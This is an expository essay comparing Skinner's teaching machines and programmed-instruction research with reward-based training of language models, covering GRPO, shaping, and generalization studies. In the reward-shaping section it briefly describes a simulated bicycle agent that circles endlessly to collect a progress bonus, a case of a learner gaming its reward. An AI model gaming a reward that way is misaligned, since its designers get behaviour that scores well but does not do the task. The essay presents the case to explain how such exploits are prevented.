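# Behaviorist teaching machines and the reward-based training of compositional skills

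## Teaching machines, reinforcement and the question of new combinations

A teaching machine presents material one small piece at a time, requires an answer to each, and immediately shows the learner whether it was right. The best-known machines date from the 1950s and are based on experiments with rats and pigeons. Their chief promoter was B. F. Skinner, a Harvard psychologist and the leading figure of behaviorism, the school that explained learning by what people and animals do and what happens as a result.

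*Teaching Machines* (Skinner, 1958) describes a model for students from junior high school through college. The pupil locks a 12-inch disk of 30 items, called frames, into the machine, and most of one frame shows through a window. A frame might be a high-school physics sentence with a missing word: when we turn on a flashlight, current flows through the fine wire in the ____ and heats it. The pupil writes "bulb" on a strip of paper and lifts a lever, which moves the written answer under a transparent cover, where it can't be changed, and uncovers the printed answer. The two match, so the pupil pushes the lever sideways, which punches a hole beside the answer and removes that frame from the next round. Returning the lever to its starting position brings up a new frame.

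After 35 such frames the pupil has filled in "filament", "emit" and "incandescent", probably with few mistakes. The pupil may have learned only 35 sentence endings, or may understand why hot things glow and be able to explain why the coil of an electric stove does, though none of the frames mentions it. The question is whether a learner rewarded for every small answer gains a skill that works on combinations nobody taught. Researchers now ask the same question about language models, which companies train partly by reward.

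Skinner expected an understanding of the subject to emerge, and he wrote that it is often surprising given the "fragmentation" that writing frames requires. His arithmetic program relied on pupils recombining what they knew. A pupil was to reach 9 × 7 = 63 by using other facts, such as that nine times a number is ten times the number minus the number, and that the digits of a multiple of nine add up to nine. But his article reports no test of the claim. Nearly 200 Harvard and Radcliffe students had worked through 48 disks on human behavior, and Skinner asked for their reactions in interviews and questionnaires but did not examine them on the material.

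Sidney Pressey, a psychologist at Ohio State University who had built multiple-choice teaching machines in the 1920s, had already warned Skinner of this problem in a letter, written some months after the two had lunch in 1954. Watters reprints the letter in *The Engineered Student*. Pressey recalled that his students learned fast while using the machine. But when he gave them some of the same material a week later, word for word in a slightly different setting, they had retained very little. When he also rephrased the test, "almost nothing seemed retained". This is one man's recollection, without figures, and it concerns machines that Skinner thought inferior to his own. It is still an early report of students answering correctly on a machine but being unable to use much of what they had learned outside it.

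### Responses and their consequences

In Skinner's terms, a *response* is any piece of behavior, such as reaching into a pocket for a pen. *Reinforcement* is a consequence that makes the response before it more likely to recur. Finding the pen, for example, makes us more likely to reach into that pocket again. Skinner's textbook *Science and Human Behavior* (online text, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014) also describes the reverse case, in which someone who has lost the pen reaches for it less and less often. Skinner called this decline *extinction*.

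The definition doesn't specify what kinds of things reinforce. According to the same textbook, the only way to find out is to make an event depend on a response and see whether the response becomes more frequent. By this test, food is a reinforcer for a hungry pigeon. The word "bulb" in the corner of a frame is a reinforcer only if pupils who uncover it become more likely to give that answer.

Reinforcing an answer makes a student more likely to give it again, but it is less clear in which situations. Because a single response cannot recur, Skinner predicted classes of responses, which he defined by their consequences. If food arrives whenever a pigeon raises its head above a certain line, every movement that crosses the line belongs to the class. The class is harder to define in the flashlight example, where confirmation follows the word "bulb" in one blank. That confirmation could strengthen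 either "write *bulb* here" or "name the part that glows", and only the second helps the student answer a question that the program never asked.

*Shaping* means rewarding successive approximations to a target behavior while raising the standard. A parent teaching a toddler to ask for water may at first hand over the cup for "wa", and some weeks later only for something closer to the whole word. Lumen Learning's *Reinforcement*, a textbook chapter, adds that reinforcement works only if the learner already produces some version of the behavior, a condition that will also matter for language models.

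*Chaining* means building a sequence in which each response cues the next. In making tea, the boiling kettle is the signal to pour, and the full pot is the signal to wait. Skinner taught poems in a similar way. Successive frames left out more and more letters, and after 20 or 24 frames the student could recite four lines without seeing the text, each part prompting the next. Even a perfectly learned chain can be useless in any other order.

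### New combinations and longer problems

A skill can extend beyond its training in two senses. One is *compositional generalization*, the ability to handle new combinations of parts and rules that each appeared in training. Someone who has learned to obey "jump twice" and "turn left" should be able to carry out "jump twice and turn left" the first time they hear it.

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, put the requirement in terms of sets. Call the basic parts *P*, the rules for joining them *R*, and the combinations of the two *C*. A fair test then meets three conditions:

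- *C*(train) ∩ *C*(test) = ∅: no combination in the test occurred in training.
- *P*(test) ⊆ *P*(train): every part in the test did occur.
- *R*(test) ⊆ *R*(train): so did every rule.

In their example, a model trains on "jump twice after run", for which the correct output is RUN JUMP JUMP, and on "run and turn left", for which it is RUN LTURN. The test command is "jump twice and turn left", and the correct output is JUMP JUMP LTURN. The second and third conditions are needed because a learner that had never seen "turn left" would fail for lack of vocabulary, whether or not it could combine phrases it knew.

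*Length generalization* means solving longer instances of a task than any seen in training. In the usual example, a learner practices adding numbers of up to three digits and is then tested on ten-digit numbers. The parts and rules are the same, since the learner still adds two digits and any carry in each column, writes one digit and moves left. The learner only has to repeat this more times without losing the place. Even so, a child who has understood carrying as "put a 1 above the tens" will get every two-digit problem right but go wrong on longer problems when the tens column also needs a carry.

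A model can do well on new combinations and still do poorly on commands that require longer outputs. Fu and Liu trained two open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on SCAN, a benchmark of simple movement commands. On new combinations involving "turn left", the models got between 69 and 79 percent of the outputs exactly right, depending on the model and the training method. On commands that required longer outputs than those in training, they got between 12 and 23 percent exactly right. The two tests have different training sets, so length may not explain the whole gap, but a gap of that size appeared with both models and every training method.

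Part of the difficulty is arithmetic, because an output counts as correct only if every action in it is correct. A learner who gets each action right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, will complete a sequence of 30 actions only about 21 percent of the time (0.95 to the power 30). A learner who has nearly mastered the individual actions can therefore appear to be failing at the whole sequence.

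Conversely, a pupil who can add two columns of any length may still be confused by a word problem that asks for a sum and then for its double, even if both operations are familiar.

### How reward trains a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, determine those probabilities. Training changes the weights, usually in stages.

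The first stage is next-token prediction on a huge body of text. Rothschild (2026) points out in *The New Associationism* that the text supplies the right answers, so no human has to label anything. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training procedure looks up the token that came next and adjusts the weights slightly to make it more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. This error falls as the probability rises, from 1.39 at a probability of 0.25 to 0.69 at 0.5.

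*Supervised fine-tuning* applies the same procedure to a smaller, chosen set of questions with example solutions. The model learns to reproduce each solution token by token, with a prescribed right answer for every token. Somebody has to write or select the solutions.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several of its own answers to a question instead of learning from a prescribed solution. A scoring system rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes scoring by a second model that has learned human preferences from scoring by an ordinary program that tests computer code or compares the final answer with the known one. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model trained first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

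Many developers turn the scores into weight changes by a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It grades each answer against the other answers to the same question. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model of that name, the *group-relative advantage* of answer *i* is

A(i) = (r(i) − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

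where r(i) is the reward for that answer. Suppose a model answers 47 + 38 four times, and a checker gives 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Sampled answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| 75 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 715 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 84 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

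These figures use a standard deviation computed by dividing by the number of answers. Some programs divide by one less than that number, which gives +1.5 and −0.5 instead. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice of divisor among the things that affect the estimate, along with group size and the variety of the rewards.

The training procedure then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. It limits each change in two ways. First, it caps the credit it gives for any shift in an answer's probability. With the cap at 20 percent, once "85" has become 20 percent more probable than it was at sampling, a further rise adds no credit in that update. Second, it penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy.

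Reward here acts as reinforcement, since a consequence follows an answer and makes similar answers more likely. But Skinner's machine confirms every correct answer, while GRPO reinforces a correct answer only if some of the others are wrong. If all four answers are correct, each reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the rewards change nothing. GRPO also reinforces rare successes more strongly. A single correct answer in four gets an advantage of +1.73, while each of three correct answers in four gets only +0.58.

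Four wrong answers also leave every advantage at zero, so some version of the behavior must already exist, which is the condition Lumen Learning gives. Fu and Liu had a form of this problem. Reinforcement learning from the start was unstable in their experiments, so they began with a round of supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek trained a version called R1-Zero without that first round. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model sampled 16 answers per question and was rewarded for a correct final result and a set format, but not for the reasoning in between. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training.

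### What the model brings to its training

Before that rise began, the model underneath R1-Zero had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a good deal of mathematics and computer code. According to the supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, this exposure let the model produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out and strengthen the good ones. A pigeon in Skinner's box starts with a repertoire of movements, and a physics pupil starts with much more, having learned to read and handled flashlights and candles, but neither starts with anything on the scale of that text.

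Rothschild defends the comparison between conditioning and machine learning but grants that the two differ in their data. He adds that the algorithms that train neural networks have no known biological counterpart, and that the networks fail in ways people do not. Slow adjustment by feedback may also produce a system that, once trained, works through a problem step by step, which in his view looks more like reasoning than conditioning. If he is right, we cannot infer what a trained model can do from the resemblance between its training and conditioning.

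The rewards also differ in kind. A pigeon receives food, and the food's effect depends on the pigeon's state. According to the textbook from the B. F. Skinner Foundation, a bird that has learned to stretch its neck for food does not do so when it is not hungry, and it eventually stops if the food stops coming. A model's reward is a number used to calculate changes to its weights. Once training ends, the weights stay as they are, so the trained behavior does not fade for lack of reward.

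Pretraining is the main obstacle to judging whether reward taught a model a new combination of skills. An experimenter can keep a fairly complete record of what a laboratory pigeon has done for food, but nobody can list everything in 14.8 trillion tokens of text. A combination missing from the reward stage may well have appeared in that text. To credit reward with a new combination, an experimenter has to build the task from parts that the text cannot have contained, or show that the same model could not do the task before the reward training.

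## How programmed instruction worked and how well it taught

*Programmed instruction* is teaching through an ordered series of frames, on a machine or on paper. Pressey, Skinner and Norman Crowder each built a version, and they differed most over how to handle wrong answers.

### Three designs

Pressey built his device around a typewriter drum, mainly to score simple tests automatically. A student read a multiple-choice question and pressed the key for an answer. The right key brought up the next question. A wrong key added one to an error count, and the student had to keep trying until he or she chose correctly. Pressey soon realized that the device could teach as well as test. Molenda (2008), in *Programmed Instruction*, traces Pressey's reasoning to three laws of learning from the psychologist Edward Thorndike: practice strengthens a response, a satisfying result strengthens it too, and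 the most recent response is the most likely to recur. The machine suited the last law especially well because a student's final response to each question was always the correct one.

Pressey also had practical reasons. An examination returned days later barely changes what a student does, and a class moves too slowly for some pupils and too fast for others. But he found little support, and in 1932 he announced that he was "regretfully dropping" the work.

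Skinner considered Pressey's device a testing machine, because students had to learn the material elsewhere first. Skinner's own interest in teaching machines began when he visited his younger daughter's fourth-grade mathematics class in November 1953. According to Hack Education's *The Rise of Programmed Instruction*, the whole class worked at one pace, and pupils sometimes waited days for a teacher to grade their work.

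Skinner's program could reinforce a right answer only after the student gave it, so he fixed the order of the frames and wanted every step to be small enough that the student could always take it. He also had students compose their answers, partly because he wanted them to recall the answer and not merely recognize it, and partly because good multiple-choice questions need plausible wrong answers, which he thought would strengthen the responses he was trying to avoid.

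His machine for younger children enforced all this mechanically. The child moved sliders to spell a word or set a number, and the machine compared the setting with a code. If they matched, the next frame appeared. If not, it cleared the answer and the child had to try again.

Crowder went back to multiple choice. In his TutorText books, each answer to a question sent the reader to a different page. Readers who chose correctly moved on, while those who chose wrongly got remedial material. Crowder called this *intrinsic programming*, but most people called it *branching*, and Skinner's kind became known as *linear*. According to Molenda, Crowder had no particular theory of learning and was simply being practical, since some readers could skip ahead and others needed help. Crowder used a wrong answer to decide which explanation a reader needed next, while Skinner usually took it as a sign that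 the programmer should rewrite the frame.

### Inside Skinner's programs

Skinner illustrated his method with six frames that teach a third- or fourth-grader to spell "manufacture".

| Frame | What the pupil sees | What the pupil supplies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The word in bold, its meaning, and an example about chair factories | The whole word, copied |
| 2 | The word with a gap, and a hint that the missing part is also in "factory" | The shared root, "fact" |
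| 3 | The word with a gap, and a hint that the missing part is also in "manual" | The root it shares with "manual" |
| 4 | The word with two gaps for the same letter | The repeated letter |
| 5 | The word with two gaps for another repeated letter | That letter |
| 6 | The example about chair factories, with the word missing | The whole word |

The frames give the pupil less and less help. The pupil first copies everything, then only selected parts. In frame 4, the pupil has to insert a letter without a model for the first time. A wrong letter there appears in two places, so it is easy to notice. By frame 6 the pupil has written or completed the word five times, and Skinner expected even a poor student to get it right.

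Skinner also expected the pupil to learn "fact" as a separate unit, which he called "atomic". If so, it should help with other words, and the root from "manual" should help with "manuscript". He doesn't report trying this, and his estimate of the work doesn't include any saving from it. He thought four grades of spelling might take 20,000 to 25,000 frames at five or six frames per word, which comes to around 4,000 words, each with its own frames.

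Skinner called the gradual removal of help *vanishing*. He applied it to maps as well as the poem. A student first describes how cities, rivers and countries lie in relation to one another on a fully labeled map, then does the same with some names incomplete or missing, and finally with no map. The student reports the same relations each time. A student who had formed a picture of the region could also work out a new relation, such as which of two cities is farther from the coast, but the exercise as Skinner describes it doesn't include that step.

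In arithmetic Skinner rejected rote drill outright. Pupils worked through all four operations with the numbers 0 to 9 before they met the number 10, and they completed equations in several forms, filling in the sum in one, a missing number in another and the plus sign in a third. Later they could reach 9 × 7 by several routes:

- Ten times the number minus the number, the rule mentioned earlier, gives 70 − 7 = 63.
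- The product of two numbers that lie either side of a third is the square of the third minus one, so 9 × 7 = 8² − 1 = 63.
- Nine times a single digit begins with one less than that digit, so the product begins with 6. Since its digits add up to nine, it ends with 3.

The last route needs two rules, neither of which gives the answer alone, so in arithmetic Skinner at least planned to teach the skill that his critics said he couldn't produce. He thought three or four grades of arithmetic would need as many frames as spelling, and that each subject would take a pupil about fifteen minutes a day.

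Frames had to be worded carefully to keep errors rare. Part of one frame in the physics program describes the sun as a powerful ____ source of light, where the answer is "incandescent". Skinner included "powerful" because students would otherwise have written "strong". Another frame uses the word "candle" partly because it sounds like part of "incandescent". Hints like these help students write the right answer, but they also let a student fill the blank from the wording alone, without thinking about hot objects. Later critics examined this problem directly.

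The programmers then tested their frames on students. Skinner wrote that one or two revisions, based on a few dozen responses, greatly improved a program. The US Air Force later required such testing and set a standard that at least 90 percent of the intended learners had to achieve 90 percent of the objectives.

By then many programs no longer needed a machine. Publishers printed the frames in books, with the answer lower on the page or on the back, and relied on readers not to look ahead. *Programming for Automated Instruction* (2014), a text from the boom years that the Mechner Foundation has put online, calls the machine "the casing of the real product", which was the program.

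### Removing one ingredient at a time

Since a program was a list of frames, researchers could easily change one feature and leave the rest alone. They published hundreds of such tests and comparisons in the 1960s, and according to Molenda's summary, Skinner's specifications were among the first ideas to fail. Neither small steps nor a linear order proved essential, and immediate confirmation (discussed in a later section) was not critical for many kinds of task.

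The findings on step size contradicted one another. *Programmed Learning*, an article in the *Training and Development Journal*, advised writers to give up the rule that material must come in small pieces, and to find the best size by trying frames out on the intended audience. This advice departs less from Skinner's rule than it seems to, because he had defined a small step as one the student can always take, so a frame that is small for one pupil may be large for another. This definition also makes his rule hard to test, because when small steps fail, a defender can always reply that they weren't small enough.

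Skinner wanted written answers, but students often seemed to do just as well by answering in their heads. Csanyi (1964), in *Programming Method and Response Mode in a Visual-Oral Task*, taught learners to identify and pronounce phonetic symbols. Some responded aloud and others silently, and the program either prompted the answer or confirmed it afterwards. Results on a multiple-choice test and a spoken test tended to favor responding aloud and confirmation, though scores varied considerably within each condition. Answering aloud suits pronunciation because learners eventually have to make the sounds. Elsewhere, writing out answers helped mainly when the terms were new or technical.

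These results are evidence against the claim that a program must control visible responses to teach. They are still consistent with the general idea of reinforcement, since a student can think of an answer, uncover the printed one and be pleased to have been right.

Skinner argued against the common belief that students learn to think by struggling. Students who come through difficult courses may be better, he wrote, but perhaps they got through because they were better to begin with. This is a fair point about selection, but it shows only that the evidence for the benefits of difficulty was weak. To show that errors do harm, someone would have to raise the error rate while keeping the content and order the same. Most changes to a program that produce more errors also alter something else.

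The theory's clearest prediction was about the order of frames. Skinner said that a machine must make sure students take the steps "in a carefully prescribed order". If every frame prepares the response to the next, shuffling the frames should ruin the program. In 1962, Roe, Case and Roe made an early comparison of ordered and scrambled frames, and students who had the scrambled version did not do reliably worse.

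In a larger experiment, *The Effects of Variations in a Self-Instructional Program on Instructional Outcomes* (Jacobs and Maier, 1965) randomly assigned 39 sixth-grade Spanish classes to an orderly or a scrambled version of a program. The pupils worked on it for 30 minutes a week, with no instruction from their teacher. After a semester, the two groups did not differ significantly in achievement, interest or attitude to programmed instruction. However, the pupils spent only about eight hours on the program, assuming a sixteen-week semester. With about twenty classes per version, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest difference.

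An experiment with 109 first-year boys at a British-style secondary school had a different result because the experimenters separated the boys by ability. The program had fifty frames of mathematics. One group worked through them in the standard order, another did blocks of frames in random order but kept the order within each block, and a third did all the frames in random order. A fourth group took the final test before doing any program. The test covered the program's material and transfer beyond it.

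Among the abler boys, order made no significant difference to time, errors or transfer. On the taught material, the abler boys with scrambled blocks did best, and significantly better than those with everything scrambled. Among the less able boys, the standard order produced the fewest errors and the highest scores on both parts of the test, and three of the four comparisons of scores were statistically significant. Fewer errors accompanied higher scores, but since the scrambling affected both, the experiment can't show that errors reduced learning. Dividing the boys by two ability levels and four treatments also left only about 14 in each group.

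How much order matters also seems to depend on the complexity of the task. Brown used a final test of complex problem solving and concluded in 1970 that order is important for complex tasks even when the learners are bright and fairly mature. Miller summed up the work on mathematics in 1969 and found that students could master the individual subtasks from a random sequence, but that a logical sequence was best overall.

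Order may still matter to learning despite the null results, which have two possible explanations. An able pupil who meets the word "filament" before its definition can keep the question in mind until the definition turns up, and so mentally put the frames in order. Or the frames may contain so many hints that a pupil can answer each one without the others, in which case the order doesn't matter because the frames weren't building on each other. Both explanations count against the strict theory, in which the program assembles a complex skill by reinforcing one small response after another, because either the pupil does much of the assembling or little assembling takes place. The theory fits better with weaker pupils and harder material, where the learner is less able to supply what the program leaves out.

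### How much students learned

Programmed instruction as a whole might still have taught better than a class, even if its individual parts were doubtful. Reviewers have combined studies comparing the two by *meta-analysis*, which converts the studies' results to a common scale and averages them. The usual scale is the difference between the two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

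James Kulik of the University of Michigan led much of this work. In 1980, Kulik, Cohen and Ebeling reviewed more than fifty studies from higher education and found that programmed instruction had an advantage of about a quarter of a standard deviation. In 1982, Kulik, Schwalb and Kulik reviewed nearly fifty studies from secondary schools and found a much smaller advantage, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

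Related methods show the same contrast. *Individualized Systems of Instruction in Secondary Schools* (1983) combined 51 studies and found only a small effect on achievement and no significant effect on critical thinking. This result held across settings and research designs but differed strikingly from the findings in colleges. *Effectiveness of Computer-based College Teaching* (Kulik, Kulik and Cohen, 1980) found small but significant gains in 59 evaluations. *The Effectiveness of Alternative Instructional Media*, a survey of programmed instruction and other media, concluded that students learn effectively from all of them and that relatively few studies find significant differences among them.

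The first computer tutors in schools presented frames much as Skinner's machines had. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, put the typical gain from these tutors at around a third of a standard deviation. They also analyzed 50 evaluations of later tutors, which give hints and feedback while the student is still working through a problem, and found a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations. These later tutors differ greatly from a fixed list of frames, so the higher figure is not evidence for Skinner's design.

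The cause of the gains that programmed instruction did achieve is also unclear. Molenda suggests that more time and effort often went into the programs than into the lessons they were compared with, and that students enjoyed the novelty. He gives most weight to the developers' practice of specifying objectives, testing the material on learners, revising it and testing it again. A textbook developed the same way might also teach well, even though it wouldn't confirm students' answers.

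### Trained items and new problems

We can't tell much from an average test gain about how students handled new combinations unless we know what was on the test. A program's author would naturally test what the program taught. The Air Force standard had the same limitation, since a program could meet it fully and still not help students with anything outside its list of objectives.

In Kulik and Fletcher's analysis, the improvement an evaluation found depended heavily on whether it used a locally developed test or a standardized one. They suggest that the match between a test and the goals of the teaching is critical. This evidence comes from the later tutors, and a standardized test doesn't necessarily test new combinations, since it may just cover topics that the lessons left out.

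A more direct comparison comes from a college course in behavior analysis, where undergraduates used a 54-page program to learn to describe an organization by its inputs, processes and outputs. Over six years they averaged about 92 percent on a quiz whose questions were almost identical to those in the program. But their instructors noticed that they had trouble applying the ideas, so researchers gave 32 of these students a written description of a recycling plant and asked them to draw a diagram of it in a blank space. They averaged 38 percent. With more explicit prompts they reached 55 percent, and with even more explicit ones, 78 percent.

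The students evidently had much of the knowledge but couldn't organize it without help. A computer version that required more responses and gave more feedback raised the unprompted score to 51 percent, though the groups came from different semesters, so some of that gain may reflect differences between the students. The gap between 92 and 38 percent is harder to explain away, although writing on a blank page is more demanding than taking a quiz of almost entirely multiple-choice questions.

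Skinner had anticipated part of this problem. He wrote that a good teacher has to "wean" students, and that the last stages of a program should be designed so that the student no longer needs the machine's help. He left the question of how well this could work to further research.

### Why the movement faded

New programs appeared at an accelerating rate until 1966, and then the number fell quickly. Skinner blamed poor programs, commercial haste and resistance from schools.

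Skinner had reason to complain about how teaching machines were sold. The publisher Grolier sold a $20 machine called the Min-Max door to door through its 5,000 encyclopedia salespeople, and sold 100,000 within two years. According to Hack Education, the sales force used Skinner's name and Harvard's even though he had asked them to stop. As for the schools, he wrote in 1976 that small communities were ideal for new kinds of instruction because administrators, politicians and teachers' organizations did not interfere there.

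Large trials in Denver and on Long Island in the early 1960s partly support his view. The materials worked, but they could make little difference in schools that kept their old routines, and schools were unwilling to reorganize. If pupils finish a year's mathematics at different times, for example, someone has to decide what each does next.

Blaming the failures on poor programs is less convincing. Many programs were no doubt poor, but the experiments on step size and order had also undermined the rules for writing good ones. Anyone who blames every failure on a bad program needs a way to recognize a good one in advance, and the rules were supposed to provide it.

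Skinner's critics thought his theory was the problem. In a 1971 review of Skinner's *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that Skinner had no evidence for his claims about controlling behavior, and that nothing in his approach was incompatible with a police state. The press had been uneasy for years, with headlines such as "Can People Be Taught Like Pigeons?" These attacks probably hurt Skinner's reputation, but Chomsky's review came five years after the number of new programs began to fall, so it can't have started the decline. Cost is also only a partial explanation, because although many schools couldn't afford the machines, programmed books didn't require them.

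Some of the methods that lasted kept the frequent answers and constant revision but had a person give the feedback. In programmed tutoring, which the psychologist Douglas Ellson developed from 1960, a tutor follows a set procedure, gives hints when the learner is stuck, and offers praise and encouragement instead of a printed answer. The tutors were often other pupils, and Molenda reports that they learned even more than the children they taught.

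## Shaping by rewarding closer and closer attempts

Skinner wrote frames that pupils could answer correctly from the start, but a trainer who wants an animal to do something it has never done has to begin by rewarding a poor approximation. In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), Skinner explained how to do this at home with a dog. According to *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep*, the word "shaping" first appeared in that article.

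The aim is for the dog to touch the handle of a low cupboard with its nose. Beforehand, the trainer repeatedly sounds a toy noisemaker and then tosses the dog a piece of food, until the sound itself works as a reinforcer. A sound can follow a movement faster than food can, and Skinner thought that a delay of even one second destroys much of the effect. The trainer then proceeds as follows, without touching the dog or talking to it:

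1. Reward something the dog already does. If it just sits there, any movement will do.
2. Raise the standard. Once the dog is moving about, reward it only for turning toward the cupboard.
3. Wait for variation. The dog soon faces the cupboard most of the time, but it still shifts around, and some of its movements take it closer.
4. Reward the movements that take it closer and ignore the rest.

The trainer keeps raising the standard in this way, next rewarding only movements that bring the nose near the handle, until the dog touches it. Skinner said even a beginner usually needs no more than five minutes.

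Krueger (2011) explains in *Sequential learning in the form of shaping* that withholding the reward (extinction) weakens the earlier approximations, which the trainer no longer wants, and makes behavior more variable, so a better version is more likely to turn up. But if none of the dog's movements ever brought its nose nearer the handle, the trainer would have nothing to reward.

The approximations can also persist in the finished behavior. Krueger describes an experiment in which Stokes and Balsam trained two groups of rats to press a lever, one by rewarding rearing and the other by rewarding nosing. The rats rewarded for rearing kept rearing as they pressed, even after long practice.

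### Setting the pace

If a trainer waits too long for the dog to approach the cupboard, the dog may stop facing it altogether. Skinner advised going back to rewarding the dog for facing the cupboard.

In *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior*, Tong, Murthy and Reddy (2025) used simulated learners to work out why this happens. The learner has to perform a fixed sequence of actions, and a simulated teacher decides how many of them it must get right to earn a reward. Suppose the sequence has ten actions and the learner starts with a 15 percent chance of getting each one right. It would complete the whole sequence about once in 170 million attempts (0.15 to the power 10), so a teacher who rewards only the whole sequence would almost never give a reward. But if the learner already performs the first four actions reliably, it will get the first five right in about 15 percent of attempts, so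 a teacher who requires only those five can reward it often.

The simplest teacher in the simulations added a required action whenever the learner's success rate passed a threshold. This worked if the learner's initial chance of getting each action right was above about 15 percent, but failed abruptly below that. Just after the teacher adds an action, the learner does what used to earn a reward and gets nothing. These failures weaken the most recently learned action and then the ones before it. If the new action occurs often enough, reinforcement strengthens them again, but otherwise the learner loses the earlier actions as well.

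Raising the standard very slowly avoids this but wastes time, because the teacher spends many trials checking that the learner can do something barely harder than before. The best teachers in the simulations raised the standard when success was high, kept it the same while success was still improving, and lowered it when success began to fall. The 15 percent figure comes from this model and may not hold for animals, but some animal evidence supports lowering the standard when the learner struggles. Krueger describes an automatic procedure, devised by Midgley and colleagues, that returned to easier approximations when rewards became too rare. It was as efficient as a human trainer at teaching rats to push a ball into a hole.

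### Bonuses for progress

Reinforcement learning has a formal counterpart to shaping, called *reward shaping*. A problem consists of states *s*, actions *a*, the probabilities of moving to each next state *s′*, and a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) for each move. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward. If the real reward comes only at the end, the designer can add a bonus *F* for progress and train the learner on *R* + *F*. But the best policy for *R* + *F* may be a bad one for *R*.

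The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrate this with a bicycle on a row of four positions. Each move along the row, in either direction, has a reward of −1, and the final move from the fourth position to the goal has a reward of 100. A rider who starts at the first position and goes straight to the goal receives a total reward of 100 − 3 = 97.

If every move along the row toward the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a forward move earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a backward move still earns −1, so going forward and back earns a total of 1. The rider can repeat this loop forever.

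| Detours (one move forward, one back) before finishing | Original reward | With a bonus of 3 for forward moves | With a bonus of 3 forward and a penalty of 3 backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| 10 | 77 | 116 | 86 |
| 100 | −103 | 206 | −94 |

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point.

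The last column of the table shows the remedy, which comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. The bonus for a move is then

*F*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the problem shrinks rewards for each step of delay. The bicycle example has no discounting, so γ is 1. Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well. A forward move along the row gains 3 and a backward move loses 3, so a detour earns no bonus and still costs two moves.

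The reason this leaves the best policy unchanged is easiest to see by adding up the bonuses along a route. Without discounting, they come to

(Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + (Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + … + (Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)) = Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀)

The potentials in between cancel, so every route from the first position to the goal, however indirect, gains the same 9 points, and the best route is still the best. With discounting, the long-run total of the bonuses is −Φ(*s*₀), which also doesn't depend on the route. More generally, the bonus lowers the value of every action available in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so it can't change which action is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus may change the best policy, unless the designer knows more about the problem.

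A dog trainer can't take back food when the dog moves away from the goal, but raising the standard for a reward can have a similar effect. Once the trainer rewards the dog only for putting its nose near the handle, the dog gains nothing by turning away from the cupboard and back again.

The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that the learner will find it. The bonus can give the learner a better start. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner receiving potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with estimates of each action's value based on the potentials. The ideal potential would be the true value of each state, which would make learning easy, but a designer would have to solve the problem first to know those values.

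### Learning the parts of a task first

Some researchers use "shaping" more broadly, for any sequence of tasks that leads from easy to hard. Krueger and Dayan (2009), in *Flexible shaping*, studied this kind of shaping with a recurrent neural network, which reads symbols one at a time and stores some information about earlier ones in memory blocks. The network learned by correcting its errors rather than from reward, so the experiment is about the order of training. Krueger's thesis gives the details.

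In the 12-AX task, the network receives a stream of numbers and letters and responds to each with "target" or "non-target". After a 1, the target is an X that immediately follows an A. After a 2, the target is a Y that immediately follows a B. In the sequence B Y A X, for example, the X is the target if the last number was a 1, and the Y is the target if it was a 2. The network has to store the last number for a long time and the previous letter for one step.

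Shaping had seven stages. In the first four, the correct response depended only on the last number, and the maximum gap between numbers grew from 12 symbols to 60. In the fifth stage, the network had to respond "target" to whatever followed an A, and in the sixth, to whatever followed a B. The seventh stage was the full task.

Networks trained only on the full task took an average of 186 epochs to learn it, with each epoch about 150 symbols long. Networks trained with shaping took 39 epochs on the full task, plus the equivalent of 74 on the earlier stages. Their total of 113 epochs was about 40 percent lower.

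This saving depended on protecting what the network had already learned. Krueger and Dayan gave the network a fresh memory block for each new subtask and switched off the blocks it had already used, then turned them all on for the full task. When they left every block on, the shaped networks took 235 epochs on the full task alone, longer than networks with no shaping. Training on the later subtasks had evidently overwritten what the networks learned from the earlier ones.

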